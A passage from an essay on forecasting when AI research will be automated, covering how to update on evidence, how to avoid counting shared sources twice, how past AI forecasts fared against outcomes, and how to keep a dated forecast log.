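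The same rule applies to evidence for later dates. Eight days after the AI Futures Project published its November 10 update, OpenAI reported only a small increase in its own rate of progress. A forecaster who moved their dates earlier because of METR should have pushed them at least a little later in response to OpenAI's report.

### When forecasters share a source

Agreement between forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance of automation by some date, and then read a report that is three times as likely to appear if you will see automation by then as if you won't. Your odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, a 43% chance. If you then hear that five experts have changed their minds because of the same report, you have learned how five people interpreted it, but you still have only one report. Counting each expert's change of mind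 as a separate report of the same strength would take you from 20% to 98%.

The November 2026 forecasts share evidence besides METR's report. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal figures and found that AI research could be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods." But one of those methods, in the AI Futures Project's list, also gets late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures.

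Forecasters also build on each other's models. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a timelines model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. His model has only eight parameters and is based on the AI Futures Project's model, so a mistake in the original's structure could be in both.

Different methods used by one person may not give independent results. In August, Kokotajlo found that time horizons, revenue and coding speed-up all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs to all three before calculating the results, which reduces the risk that he adjusted them to agree, but all the guesses were still his. He and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

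Forecasts that share evidence can still be right, and several people reading one report can catch mistakes, as Tadepalli did with his own explainer. A reader can avoid counting the same evidence twice by writing down what each forecast rests on and counting the sources instead of the forecasters.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecast dates for advanced AI have often moved earlier. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, that date was 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

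The shift was uneven. Of the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, with an average change of one year. Answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. People asked for the chance by a given year put the 50% point 34 years away, while people asked for the year at a given chance put it 17 years away. A changed date shows only that opinion moved, and you need outcomes to find out whether the forecasts were wrong.

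In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progress was one of the biggest surprises. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal in 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

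The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than a program that continued the current trend.

People who follow AI closely have done better. At the start of 2025, an online survey collected predictions for that year from 421 forecasters, most of whom already expected very advanced AI within 15 years. Their median forecasts for two benchmarks were almost exactly right, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated the scores on two other benchmarks. Their biggest miss was the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached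 $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they forecast.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026 its authors found that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026)). Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but SWE-bench scores and the speed-up from AI were behind. Second Thoughts objected that 65% was generous, because the speed-up was only 17% of what the authors had predicted and most of the other measures were weak evidence of real-world ability. By August the authors put the pace at 70–90%.

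If METR is right, the speed-up that had lagged furthest behind the scenario in February was five months ahead of it in November. Either AI's effect on research grew very quickly in 2026, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's *Bio Anchors* report, 2020 | Human-level AI around the 2050s | Still open, but about 20 years too late according to Astral Codex Ten | Probably too slow |
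| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | AI solves problems like the Millennium Prize problems in about 27 years | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026, in a proof written with Claude and checked in Lean | Too slow |
| 421 forecasters, start of 2025 | Five benchmarks and revenue for 2025 | Benchmarks mostly close, revenue almost double | Mixed, mostly too slow |
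| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Rapid progress through 2027 | 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, 70–90% by August 2026 | Too fast |
| Wharton researchers, early 2026 | METR's trend soon flattens | The next model broke the forecast (Astral Codex Ten) | Too slow |

Most of these errors underestimated how fast AI would improve, including those from general AI researchers, superforecasters and older models. *AI 2027* is the clear exception, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, now predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. So the record is a good reason to move a forecast earlier if it started from a general survey, but not if it started from the AI Futures Project's prediction.

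Scoring forecasts early also makes them look more biased toward late dates than they were. If someone predicts an event for 2050 and it happens in 2026, the error is visible in 2026, but if it still hasn't happened by 2060, nobody could have counted that error until 2050 had passed. This affects the Olympiad and mathematics rows most, and predictions about a fixed year less.

Predictions about politics and culture have done worse than technical ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that *AI 2027* expected China to centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. The 2027 dates are conditional on no one slowing AI development, which is partly a political question and so may be harder to forecast than the dates themselves.

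### A forecast log

If you keep a written log, you can score your forecasts later, and it is harder to explain away a surprise. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is a useful precedent. It grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would change each grade.

This entry uses the claim about research judgment. The last row uses the invented numbers from the start of the section.

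| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI models are worse than experts at choosing the better of two AI safety proposals |
| Source | *TASTE*, a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals |
| As-of date | August 2026 or earlier (best model 60%, people an estimated 77%) |
| Last recheck | November 2026 (newer models near chance, one below it) |
| Verdict | Still holds |
| Next trigger | A model clearly above GPT-6.2 Astra on the ECI, or the end of March 2027, whichever comes first |
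| Pass mark | 65 of 92 pairs |
| Effect on the forecast if the claim falls | Chance that weak judgment blocks automation drops from 80% to 30%, and the chance of automation by the end of 2028 rises from 14% to 37% |

The March date is four months after the last recheck, which is about how long the time horizon takes to double. The pass mark is lower than the human score to allow for luck. A model as good as the experts would get at least 65 pairs right more than nine times in ten, and a model that was right 60% of the time would do so about once in 40 tries.

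When a recheck changes the verdict, add a new dated entry and leave the old one as it is. If you change the forecast for some other reason, such as a new METR report, record that separately and name the source. You can then see whether several changes came from the same evidence.
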